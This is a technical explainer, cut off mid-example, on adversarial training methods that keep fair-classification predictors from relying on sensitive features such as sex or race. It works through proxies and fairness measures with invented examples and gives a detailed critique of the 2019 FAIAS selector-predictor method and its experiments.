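# Adversarial games that remove sensitive information from predictors: selectors, predictors and where the games fail

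## Sensitive features, proxies and training by opposing objectives

Adversarial methods for fair machine learning train two neural networks against each other so that one of them, the predictor, relies less on a person's sex, race or age. The predictor is a classifier that takes facts about a person, called features, and predicts something, such as whether that person has a high income or will reoffend. Designers disagree about what the second network should do, and what information the training can remove depends on that choice.

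These methods are among hundreds of techniques for reducing bias in such systems, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025). The best-known case behind the work is the 2016 examination of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS is a risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, used in setting bail. It wrongly marked as high risk many people who stayed out of trouble for the next two years, and it did so at about twice the rate for Black defendants as for white ones, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125.

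The sensitive feature is the input that records group membership. Its symbol is $a$, or $x_k$ when it is the $k$-th input. The obvious remedy is to delete the feature.

### Why deletion is not enough

Take 200 invented employees, half of them women, and a predictor that must say who earns a high income.

| | Managers | Clerks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20, of whom 8 high earners | 80, of whom 32 high earners | 100, of whom 40 high earners |
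| Men | 60, of whom 36 high earners | 40, of whom 24 high earners | 100, of whom 60 high earners |

Within each sex, occupation does not help predict who is a high earner, because 40% of women and 60% of men are high earners in either job. A predictor that is given sex and trained only for accuracy will therefore label every man a high earner and every woman a low earner, which is correct for 120 of the 200 people. If sex is removed, the most accurate rule is to label managers high and clerks low, since 44 of the 80 managers (55%) and 56 of the 120 clerks (47%) are high earners. This rule labels 60 men and 20 women as high earners. Occupation is predictive here only because most of the managers are men.

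Occupation is a proxy here, a feature that is not itself sensitive but carries information about the sensitive feature. *Approaching Machine Learning Fairness through Adversarial Network* (Wang and Huang, 2019) gives the example of a job applicant's university, which can indicate race because the racial makeup of students differs between universities. Wang and Huang call dropping the sensitive feature while keeping its proxies "fairness through blindness"; other authors call it "unawareness".

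Removing the sensitive feature narrowed the gap in the table from 100 percentage points to 40. A simulation in the Stanford text is only weak evidence that removal can also widen a gap, because it dropped a second variable at the same time. A model that used the sensitive feature, a proxy and a person's true ability to repay gave the two groups average predictions 0.105 apart, while a model that used only the proxy put them 0.147 apart. A rough calculation from the simulation's equations gives a gap of about 0.04 if only the sensitive feature is removed. That removal alone would therefore have cut the gap by more than half, and the remaining gap would have come through the proxy.

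The effect of deleting a sensitive feature depends on how well the remaining features, taken together, reveal the group. The textbook chapter *Classification* points out that many weak clues add up to a strong one. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and the group averages lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart. One such feature identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, while a hundred independent ones together do so 84% of the time. With enough such features, deleting the sensitive one changes almost nothing, because a new classifier can compute much the same function from the others. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this overlap "redundant encodings".

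Deleting the proxies too is rarely practical. The course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* notes that people cannot always anticipate the patterns a model will use to approximate the sensitive feature. Many proxies are also useful for the task itself, as occupation would be in any realistic table of incomes. A procedure that finds the proxies by itself is therefore appealing.

### Two measures of fairness

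Any such procedure needs a yardstick. Write $y$ for the true outcome and $\hat y$ for the prediction, with 1 for "high earner". Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the sensitive feature, which for two groups and a yes-or-no prediction means

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 0) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 1).$$

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same comparison separately among people with the same true outcome:

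$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 0, y) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 1, y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

For $y = 1$ this is the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the predictor labels as such. For $y = 0$ it is the false positive rate, the share of low earners whom it labels high by mistake. Three ways of labelling the 200 employees show how the measures come apart:

| Rule | Labelled high (women / men) | True positive rate (women / men) | False positive rate (women / men) |
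|---|---|---|---|
| Label managers high | 20% / 60% | 20% / 60% | 20% / 60% |
| Label everyone correctly | 40% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Label 40 high-earning men and 40 women drawn at random | 40% / 40% | 40% / 67% | 40% / 0% |

The manager rule fails both tests. Its true positive rate for women is 8 out of 40, and its false positive rate for women is 12 out of 60. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 20 points, since more of the men are high earners. The last rule meets demographic parity even though it selects carelessly among the women. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for both reasons. It can rule out a perfect prediction, and it can allow a decision-maker to pick well in one group and blindly in the other.

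Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it treats the recorded outcome as the truth. According to *Classification*, equal error rates do no good when the record they are measured against reflects an injustice.

Nor can a designer simply ask for both. Let $p_a$ be the share of true positives in group $a$ (0.4 and 0.6 in the example), and let equalized odds hold, so that one true positive rate TPR and one false positive rate FPR apply to everybody. Group $a$ then receives positive predictions at the rate $\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p_a$, and the two groups differ by

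$$(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_1 - p_0).$$

This is zero only if the groups have the same share of positives or if TPR equals FPR, which means the prediction carries no information about the outcome. A method that scores well on one measure may therefore score poorly on the other.

The COMPAS score fails both. Counting scores of 5 and above (out of 10) as high risk, the Stanford text reports that 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of white defendants are labeled high risk. The true positive rates are 71.5% for Black defendants and 50.4% for white defendants, and the false positive rates are 42.3% and 22.0%, respectively.

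### Training as a game

Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make a single loss small. The tool is the gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space where the loss climbs fastest; the training algorithm takes a small step the opposite way and repeats. An adversarial method has two sets of parameters, $\phi$ and $\theta$, and one quantity $V$ that the first player wants small and the second wants large:

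$$\min_{\phi} \max_{\theta} V(\phi, \theta).$$

What one side gains the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the solution as two nested loops, with the maximisation inside and the minimisation outside. Running the inner loop to its end before every outer step would cost far too much, so in practice both players take small steps. In simultaneous gradient descent and ascent, with step size $\eta$,

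$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\, \nabla_\phi V, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta V,$$

where the algorithm computes both gradients at the current position before either player moves. Alternating schemes let one player move first and compute the other's gradient afterwards.

A game with one number per player shows the process. Let $V = u^2 + 2uv - v^2$, with $u$ descending and $v$ ascending, both starting at 1, and a step size of 0.1. The first step takes $u$ to 0.6 and leaves $v$ at 1. The second takes them to 0.28 and 0.92, and further steps spiral in towards $u = v = 0$. That point is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. With $v$ fixed at 0, $V$ is $u^2$, which is lowest at $u = 0$, and with $u$ fixed at 0, $V$ is $-v^2$, which is highest at $v = 0$.

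Training of this kind became common after 2014, when *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, used it to produce artificial images. Their generator turns random noise into imitation data, and their discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. At equilibrium, the imitations follow the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator outputs one half for every sample. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trace the idea to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one network learned features that a second network could not predict from each other.

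Goodfellow and colleagues proved that adversarial training converges when the players can adopt any function, but conceded that the proof does not apply to actual networks, which have a limited set of parameters. This gap between theory and practice remains. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of optimisation methods, notes that the classical conditions for reaching a min-max solution do not hold when both players are neural networks.

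### Three places for the second player

Designers of fair predictors have put the second player at three points along the path from input to output.

Wang and Huang, and later Jang, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Adversarial Fairness Network*, add a selector, a network that sets the probability of showing each feature to the predictor. A mask drawn at random from these probabilities determines which features are shown, and hidden features enter the predictor as zeros. The selector and predictor are trained with opposing objectives for the sensitivity loss, the average change in the predictor's output when the sensitive feature is added to the selected ones.

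Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, instead attach an adversary to the predictor's output. The adversary is trained to predict the sensitive feature from that output alone if the aim is demographic parity, and from the output and the true outcome if the aim is equalized odds.

A network's representation is the vector of internal values that it computes from an input and passes to its later layers. Edwards and Storkey train their adversary on this representation, as do Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. They hope that an organisation could clean a representation once and give it to others, who could then train any predictor on it without reintroducing the bias.

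| Second player | Its goal | Goal of the network it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Selector, on the input features | Show the features with which adding $a$ changes the prediction most | Predict the outcome, and change little when $a$ is added |
| Adversary, on the prediction | Guess $a$ from the prediction | Predict the outcome, and make that guess fail |
| Adversary, on the representation | Guess $a$ from the representation | Keep what the task needs, and make that guess fail |

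The selector differs from an adversary, which measures dependence. An adversary's training step leaves the predictor's output unchanged and only improves how well the adversary predicts $a$ from it. For example, given the output of the manager rule, an adversary would guess "man" for everyone labelled high and "woman" for everyone else. It would be right 140 times out of 200, compared with 100 for a guess made without the output. Edwards and Storkey therefore describe the adversary as an "adaptive measure of dependence".

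A selector increases the predictor's dependence on the sensitive feature $a$ by hiding features that could stand in for it. It does not predict $a$ itself, and Jang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no separate network to do so. Suppose a predictor outputs the correct probability of a high income given its input features. If those features include occupation, adding a person's sex changes the estimate by 8.3 percentage points on average over the 200 employees. If occupation is hidden, adding sex changes it by 10 points. A selector trained to maximize this change will hide occupation, which is how Wang and Huang expect it to find proxies that nobody has listed in advance.

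### The recurring datasets

Experiments with these methods return to the same few collections of data.

- Adult consists of US census records, 45,222 of them in Edwards and Storkey's version. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year from features such as occupation, education and weekly hours, and the sensitive feature is usually sex.
- COMPAS, as a dataset, holds the Broward County defendants' records, on which researchers train predictors of their own. The task is to predict reoffending within two years, though what the records show is re-arrest, which also depends on whom the police watch. Wang and Huang treat sex as the sensitive feature, Jang and colleagues race.
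- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, with yes-or-no labels for visible traits such as smiling. The input is a grid of pixels, so there is no column for sex that anyone could delete.

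## The 2019 game between a selector and a predictor

Wang and Huang call their method FAIAS, short for "FAIrness through AdverSarial network". It aims to find a reduced set of input features that carries no sensitive information, and to train a predictor whose output barely changes when the sensitive feature is added back. Wang and Huang argue that earlier methods lost accuracy because they corrected only the data or only the model, which left the two poorly matched. FAIAS instead trains the selector and the predictor together.

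### One person, two passes

A person enters as a list of $d$ features, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, of which $x_k$ is the sensitive one. The selector $g^\theta$ turns this list into $d$ probabilities. The algorithm then makes a separate random draw for each feature, as if tossing $d$ differently weighted coins (statisticians call these Bernoulli draws). The result is a mask $\mathbf{s}$ with a 1 for each feature shown and a 0 for each feature hidden, and its probability is

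$$\pi_\theta(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} g_j^\theta(\mathbf{x})^{s_j}\,\bigl(1 - g_j^\theta(\mathbf{x})\bigr)^{1 - s_j}.$$

Suppose the features are sex, occupation and weekly hours, and the selector shows them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability that the mask shows only occupation is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04.

The predictor $f^\phi$ now processes the same person twice. The first pass, $f^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s})$, uses only the features that the mask shows. The second, $f^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s} \cup \{k\})$, uses those features plus the sensitive one. The sensitivity loss is the average distance between the two outputs, over people and over masks:

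$$l_{sen}(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s} \sim \pi_\theta}\, \bigl\| f^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s} \cup \{k\}) - f^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}) \bigr\|.$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, this distance is proportional to the change in the predicted probability. If the predictor gives an employee a 0.62 chance of a high income when sex is hidden and a 0.70 chance when it is shown, the change is 0.08. If the mask already shows sex, both passes receive the same input and the change is zero. Training the selector to raise the loss therefore makes it less likely to show the sensitive feature, whether or not it hides the proxies.

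The prediction loss is the usual cross-entropy, which penalises the predictor for giving the true class a low probability. With $c$ classes, and $y_l$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, it is

$$l_{pred}(\theta, \phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s} \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_{l=1}^{c} y_l \log f_l^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}).$$

Wang and Huang omit the minus sign from the loss, both in its definition and in the update rule. Training with the loss as printed would push the probability of the right answer towards zero. They report good accuracy, so the mistake is presumably in the paper and not in the code.

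Only the first pass counts towards the prediction loss. The predictor therefore learns how sex relates to income only from masks that show sex, and those become rarer as the selector learns to hide it.

Put together, the two players pursue

$$\max_\theta\; l_{sen}(\theta, \phi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\phi\; l_{sen}(\theta, \phi) + l_{pred}(\theta, \phi).$$

Only the predictor's objective includes accuracy. If the selector hides the most useful feature in the data, the predictor's loss rises, but the selector's objective changes only through any effect on $l_{sen}$. The game is therefore zero-sum only in the sensitivity loss. The two losses enter the predictor's update with equal weight, so a user cannot adjust the weights to get a little more accuracy in exchange for a little less fairness. Jang and colleagues later added an accuracy term for the selector and an adjustable weight.

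### How each player learns

The predictor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with gradients from both passes. Wang and Huang's sensitivity loss uses the distance between the outputs, not its square, so for a single output the gradient pulls the two passes together equally strongly whether they are 0.3 or 0.003 apart. At a distance of exactly zero, their formula divides zero by zero. This happens whenever the mask already shows the sensitive feature, so a working program has to handle that case separately.

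The selector needs another technique. A small change in $\theta$ alters how often each mask comes up, but any given mask still consists of the same zeros and ones, and so no gradient flows back through it. Wang and Huang use what is known as a score-function gradient. Write $R(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s})$ for the distance between the two outputs. For one person,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \pi_\theta R = \sum_{\mathbf{s}} R\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \pi_\theta R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s} \sim \pi_\theta} \bigl[ R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \bigr].$$

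The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The expression on the right is an average over masks, so the algorithm can estimate it by drawing a mask, measuring $R$, and multiplying $R$ by $\nabla \log \pi$. It doesn't have to differentiate the predictor to update the selector, because it needs only the value of $R$.

In the experiments each feature has one parameter $\theta_j$, and the probability of showing it is $p_j = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta_j})$. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ then reduces to $s_j - p_j$, and with step size $\alpha$ the update becomes

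$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j + \alpha\, R\, (s_j - p_j).$$

For the employee above, with only occupation shown and a change of 0.08, the parameter for sex moves by −0.040, the one for occupation by +0.016 and the one for hours by −0.072, each times the step size. Occupation goes up simply because the mask showed it, and hours go down because the mask hid them. A single draw says little about which features are proxies. What counts is the average over many draws, which works out as

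$$\alpha\, p_j (1 - p_j) \bigl( \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_j = 0] \bigr).$$

The selector becomes more likely to show a feature if adding sex changes the predictor's output more when that feature is visible, and less likely if adding sex changes the output less.

This formula also shows what can happen because the selector's objective has no accuracy term. Suppose weekly hours carry no information about sex and shift the predicted probability by the same amount for men and women. Showing hours then does not change the effect of adding sex, so on average training does not move the parameter for hours, however much they help the prediction. Wang and Huang start $\theta$ at random values. If hours happened to start with a 0.5 probability of being shown, the predictor would have to do without them half the time, and nothing in the selector's objective would correct this.

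In each training step, the algorithm computes the probabilities, draws a mask and makes both passes for every person in a small batch. It then updates the selector to increase the sensitivity loss, and after that updates the predictor to reduce both losses. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of people, parameters and iterations.

### A case where the selector finds the proxy

Wang and Huang expect a selector searching for large changes to leave proxies out, since a visible proxy already gives the predictor most of the information that the sensitive feature would. A small example supports this. The sensitive feature $a$, one other feature $z$ and the outcome $y$ are each 0 or 1, with $a$ split evenly. The outcome matches $a$ 80% of the time, and $z$ matches $a$ 90% of the time. Once $a$ is known, $z$ gives no further information about $y$, so $z$ is a pure proxy. The predictor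 outputs the correct probability that $y = 1$ given the features shown, and it can distinguish a hidden feature from a 0.

With nothing shown, the predictor can only output 0.50. With only $z = 1$ shown, $a = 1$ has a 90% chance, so the prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. By symmetry, it is 0.26 for $z = 0$. Once $a$ is shown, the output is always 0.80 or 0.20.

| Features shown | Share of people | Output without $a$ | Output with $a$ | Change |
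|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.30 |
| $z$, which agrees with $a$ | 90% | 0.74 or 0.26 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.06 |
| $z$, which disagrees with $a$ | 10% | 0.74 or 0.26 | 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.54 |

The average change is 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.108 when $z$ is shown, compared with 0.30 when nothing is shown. If the selector shows $z$ with probability $p$ and always hides $a$, the sensitivity loss is $0.30 - 0.192p$, which is largest at $p = 0$. Starting from $p = 0.5$, the average update to the parameter for $z$ is 0.25 × (0.108 − 0.30) = −0.048 times the step size. The update stays negative as $p$ falls, so the selector stops showing the proxy, as intended.

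Anyone guessing $a$ from the visible features could be right 90% of the time before and 50% afterwards. The predictor also loses accuracy. It could have guessed $y$ correctly 74% of the time from $z$, and without $z$ it can do no better than a coin toss. Here there was no way to remove the information with a smaller loss of accuracy, since $z$ is informative about $y$ only through $a$. But the selector would have made the same choice even if there had been, because its objective doesn't include accuracy.

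The paper has a second slip. In the algorithm box, the selector's update uses the signed change in the output, but the derivation uses the magnitude of that change. With the same numbers as above and nothing shown, adding $a$ raises the output by 0.30 for half the people and lowers it by 0.30 for the other half, so the average signed change is zero. The average is also zero with $z$ shown. This holds for any predictor that outputs correct probabilities and any mask drawn without regard to the person, so a selector trained by the printed rule would receive only noise.

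The example assumes that the predictor outputs the correct probability in both passes. In the actual game, the predictor is also learning to ignore $a$, which shrinks both 0.30 and 0.11. The argument for maximising sensitivity does not establish where the two players converge.

### The experiments

Wang and Huang tested FAIAS on three datasets. Besides COMPAS, they used records of German loan applicants and of a bank's marketing campaign.

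| Dataset | People | Features | Task | Sensitive feature | People in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | Personal status and sex | 200 |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | 401 | Accused of a new crime within two years | Sex | about 1,230 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 17 | Will the client take out a term deposit? | Age | about 9,040 |

They split each dataset at random into 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and repeated everything with five different splits. The predictor was a neural network with four layers of 200 nodes each. The selector was a single vector of probabilities used for everybody, because they expected the right selection to be the same across people. Their equations also allow the selector to be a network that takes each person's features as input.

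The competing methods came from AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, an open-source toolkit that Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced in *AI Fairness 360*. The comparison without any fairness measure was logistic regression, a simple model that forms a weighted sum of the features, and it received all of them, the sensitive one included. Four methods were meant to improve on it:

- Reweighing gives training examples different weights depending on their group and outcome.
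- The disparate impact remover edits feature values to make the groups more alike, while keeping the ranking of people within each group.
- Adversarial debiasing is the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, with an adversary on the prediction.
- Calibrated equalized odds postprocessing leaves the model alone and changes some of its output labels.

Wang and Huang present the results only as bar charts. They report that FAIAS had the best accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) on all three datasets, and "equivalent or better" results on three measures of fairness. Their conclusion makes the stronger claim that FAIAS outperformed every other method in both accuracy and fairness.

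### How far the results can be trusted

FAIAS has to meet a fairness requirement and hides part of the input from its predictor, so it is surprising at first that it was more accurate than an unrestricted model that could use every input. The most likely reason is the size of its network. With 20 inputs, a predictor of this design has more than 80,000 parameters, while logistic regression has 21. The larger network could easily be an advantage on Bank Marketing, with about 27,000 people to train on, but may not be on German Credit, with 600. The neural competitor, adversarial debiasing, was also smaller, at least in the AIF360 toolkit's standard version, which has a single hidden layer of 200 units.

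Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify a common error in the field, which is to credit a fairness method with gains in fairness or accuracy that may come entirely from a better underlying model. They trained 11,000 models, most of them on large US census datasets. To compare the models on an equal footing, they "unprocessed" each one by choosing a separate cut-off score for each group to maximize accuracy, regardless of fairness. They could then match or beat every fairness method they tried, at any chosen level of equality in error rates, by adjusting the most accurate model's cut-offs by group. They did not test FAIAS or any other adversarial method, so their result does not show that FAIAS's gains were spurious. It does show that the 2019 work needed to include the same four-layer network trained on all the features without a selector, a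 control that Jang and colleagues included in 2024.

The tuning also favoured FAIAS on fairness. Wang and Huang chose the thresholds for three of the competing methods to give the best balanced accuracy on the validation data, then used those thresholds in the fairness charts. They do not report tuning the weight that controls how strongly the adversary acts in adversarial debiasing.

Then there are the fairness measures themselves. The absolute equal opportunity difference is standard: it is the gap between groups in the true positive rate. Wang and Huang define their second measure, the absolute average odds difference, as the gap in balanced accuracy. The usual definition, which Bellamy and colleagues give, is the mean of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in true positive rates. Write $\Delta\text{TPR}$ and $\Delta\text{FPR}$ for these gaps. Since the true negative rate is one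 minus the false positive rate, the two definitions come to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\Delta\text{TPR} - \Delta\text{FPR}\bigr| \quad \text{(Wang and Huang)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\Delta\text{TPR} + \Delta\text{FPR}\bigr| \quad \text{(usual)}.$$

The sign greatly changes the result. Between Black and white defendants, the COMPAS score's true positive rates differ by 21.1 percentage points and its false positive rates by 20.3. The average odds difference is 20.7 points by the usual definition but 0.4 by the one in the 2019 paper, which makes the score look almost perfectly fair. The usual definition can also hide unfairness because gaps in opposite directions cancel, so AIF360 also offers a version that averages the absolute values of the gaps. Wang and Huang may have run the toolkit's function and only described it wrongly. The charts don't show whether they did, so this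 measure is hard to count as evidence.

The third measure, the Theil index, comes from the study of income inequality and makes no reference to groups at all. As Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* sets out, it starts from a "benefit" for each person, $b_i = \hat y_i - y_i + 1$. This is 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for someone wrongly labelled positive and 0 for someone wrongly labelled negative. Let $r_i$ be a person's benefit divided by the average benefit. The index $T$ is then the average of $r_i \ln r_i$ over all $n$ people:

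$$T = \frac{r_1 \ln r_1 + \dots + r_n \ln r_n}{n}.$$

If a classifier wrongly labels ten of 200 people negative and another ten positive, the index is about 0.07. It is the same whether the errors fall evenly on men and women or the ten wrongly labelled negative are all women and the ten wrongly labelled positive are all men. A classifier that makes no errors scores zero. An accurate model therefore tends to do well on this measure, and FAIAS gets credit a second time for the accuracy that its larger network may explain.

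Another problem with German Credit is that its "personal status and sex" variable doesn't reveal an applicant's sex. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, single men and non-single women share one code. The groups FAIAS equalised there were therefore not men and women. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, advises treating experiments that extract sex from this variable as "noisy at best". The survey also cautions about COMPAS, partly because researchers have no standard way of cleaning it, which makes their versions hard to compare.

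Five splits are too few for small differences between bars in the German Credit fairness chart to be meaningful. A German Credit test set contains about 140 applicants with good credit. If 40 of them belong to the smaller group, one changed prediction moves that group's true positive rate by 2.5 percentage points. Bellamy and colleagues used 25 splits of German Credit and still found much more uncertainty in its results than in those for larger datasets. On Adult, they found much more uncertainty in the fairness measures than in accuracy.

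The data preparation may have weakened the training signal. Wang and Huang scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1, and they also replaced hidden features with 0. If sex is a single column of zeros and ones, hiding it doesn't change the input for anyone in the group coded 0. Their sensitivity loss is then zero no matter what the predictor does, and the selector learns only from the other group. Jang and colleagues list the values of the sensitive feature as 1 and 2 in their algorithm, which avoids the problem.

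The largest gap is that Wang and Huang do not directly test whether their method achieves its purpose. They conclude that their feature sampling can "eliminate the sensitive information", but their fairness measures all concern errors. Predictions can have equal error rates across groups and still reveal information about the group, as a perfect predictor's do whenever one group has a higher rate of positive outcomes. A direct test would train one new classifier to guess the sensitive feature from the features that the selector leaves visible, and another to guess it from the predictions. Wang and Huang also do not report the selector's final probabilities, which would have shown whether it had hidden the likely proxies.

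## What the 2019 objectives reward

Wang and Huang do not analyse where their game settles, but this can be derived from the definitions of the two losses. The derivations below include small invented examples.

### Blindness is an equilibrium

Suppose the selector never shows the sensitive feature $x_k$ and shows the other features in some fixed pattern. The prediction loss depends only on the first pass, where $x_k$ is always hidden, so the predictor can set all its weights on $x_k$ to zero without losing accuracy. Its two passes then give the same output, and the sensitivity loss is zero, its minimum. A predictor that ignores $x_k$ and makes the best use of the visible features cannot improve on either loss.

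The selector cannot improve its position either. The predictor ignores $x_k$ whatever else is visible, so

$$l_{sen}(\theta, \phi) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

This pair of strategies is an equilibrium whichever of the other features the selector shows. In one such equilibrium, the selector hides $x_k$ and shows every proxy, which is fairness through blindness, the remedy the method was designed to replace.

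The example of 200 employees from the introduction has two equilibria with very different results. If the selector hides sex and shows occupation, the predictor follows the manager rule, which predicts a high income for three times as many men as women. If the selector hides occupation too, the predictor gives everybody the same 50% chance of a high income. The sensitivity loss is zero in both cases, so the selector's objective does not favour either.

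No equilibrium has a positive sensitivity loss. If the loss were positive, the selector could raise it by showing $x_k$ less often. If the selector already never showed $x_k$, the predictor could reduce the loss to zero without worsening the rest of its objective. The game therefore determines how the predictor treats the sensitive feature, but not which proxies stay visible.

That depends on where training starts and on what happens while the predictor still reacts to $x_k$. Wang and Huang report using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so one step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. If they used the same rate for the selector, lowering a feature's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 would take about 22,000 steps, all in the same direction. If the predictor stops reacting to $x_k$ before then, the proxy stays partly visible.

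A sensitivity loss near zero is therefore poor evidence that the sensitive information is gone. Tools that explain a model by scoring each feature's importance have the same weakness. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) warns that people can manipulate many of them to show low importance for the sensitive feature with little change to the model's output. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term "correlation laundering" for cases where proxies receive the importance that belongs to the sensitive feature.

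### Predictors that add up their features

What the selector learns before the predictor goes blind depends on the kind of predictor. Take a linear one, which multiplies each visible feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}) = c + \sum_j w_j s_j x_j.$$

Adding $x_k$ to a mask that omits it changes the output by $|w_k x_k|$, whichever other features are visible, so the average update to the selector's parameter for every other feature is zero. The selector learns to hide $x_k$ itself but learns nothing about proxies, and the probabilities for the other features drift at random.

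A logistic predictor computes the same kind of sum, $u$, and converts it to a probability with the S-shaped curve $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If $x_k$ contributes 1 to the sum, adding it raises the probability by 0.231 when the other features sum to 0, but by only 0.029 when they sum to 3. Masks that keep the predicted probability near 0.5 therefore give a larger sensitivity loss, so the selector's objective rewards removing informative features.

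Suppose sex contributes +1 for men and −1 for women. Weekly hours contribute +3 or −3 and are unrelated to sex. A proxy contributes +0.5 or −0.5, with the same sign as sex's contribution in 90% of people. The table shows the effect of making one of these features visible while the other stays hidden. The updates are in units of the step size, for a feature that starts with a probability of 0.5.

| Visible feature | Average change when sex is added | Average update to the feature's parameter |
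|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | |
| Proxy | 0.200 | −0.008 |
| Hours | 0.051 | −0.045 |

The push to hide hours is almost six times as strong as the push to hide the proxy, even though hours contain no information about sex and are by far the more useful feature. The 2019 predictor is a deeper network, but its last layer is a softmax, which for two classes is the same logistic curve, so sex also has less effect on its predictions when they are confident. Jang and colleagues later gave the selector an accuracy term, which works against the push to hide useful features.

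The proxy attracts so little attention here because its weight is fixed. Wang and Huang's reasoning holds only if the predictor relies more on the proxy when sex is hidden than when it is visible. Statisticians know the increased reliance when sex is hidden as omitted-variable bias. If a model is fitted without a relevant variable, the weights on correlated variables shift to compensate.

*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) avoids that shift without looking for proxies. The model is trained with the sensitive feature included, and everyone is then given the same value of it at prediction time. For the 200 employees, this removes the gap between men and women completely. Occupation makes no difference within either sex, so it gets no weight when sex is in the model, and everyone receives the same prediction once sex is fixed. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS,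 linear models trained this way scored lower on both of the paper's measures of discrimination than models trained without the sensitive feature. However, the method does not aim for demographic parity. A feature that predicts the outcome within each group keeps its weight, even if it is more common in one of them.

### When the selector's reasoning holds

There is a case in which maximising the sensitivity loss does exactly what Wang and Huang intended. Let $a$ be 0 or 1, and let $r$ be the probability that $a = 1$ given a person's visible features. Assume that the predictor outputs the true probability of $y = 1$ for whatever features it receives, and that switching $a$ from 0 to 1 always shifts this probability by the same amount $\beta$:

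$$P(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}_s, a) = c(\mathbf{x}_s) + \beta a.$$

Without $a$, the predictor outputs the average, $c(\mathbf{x}_s) + \beta r$. Adding $a$ then changes the output by $|\beta|(1 - r)$ for people with $a = 1$, who make up a share $r$ of those with the same visible features, and by $|\beta| r$ for the rest. Averaging over everyone gives

$$l_{sen} = 2\,|\beta|\; \mathbb{E}[\, r(1 - r)\,].$$

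This is zero when the visible features reveal $a$ completely, and largest when $r$ is the same for everybody, meaning the features reveal nothing about $a$. The formula reproduces the earlier figures for the pure proxy, where $\beta$ was 0.6, and for the employees, where it was 0.2.

The formula holds only if $\beta$ is the same across people and masks. This fails when a feature interacts with $a$, meaning its effect on the outcome differs between the groups. The extreme case is an exclusive-or, where $y$ is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. Let $a$ be evenly split and agree with $b$ 70% of the time.

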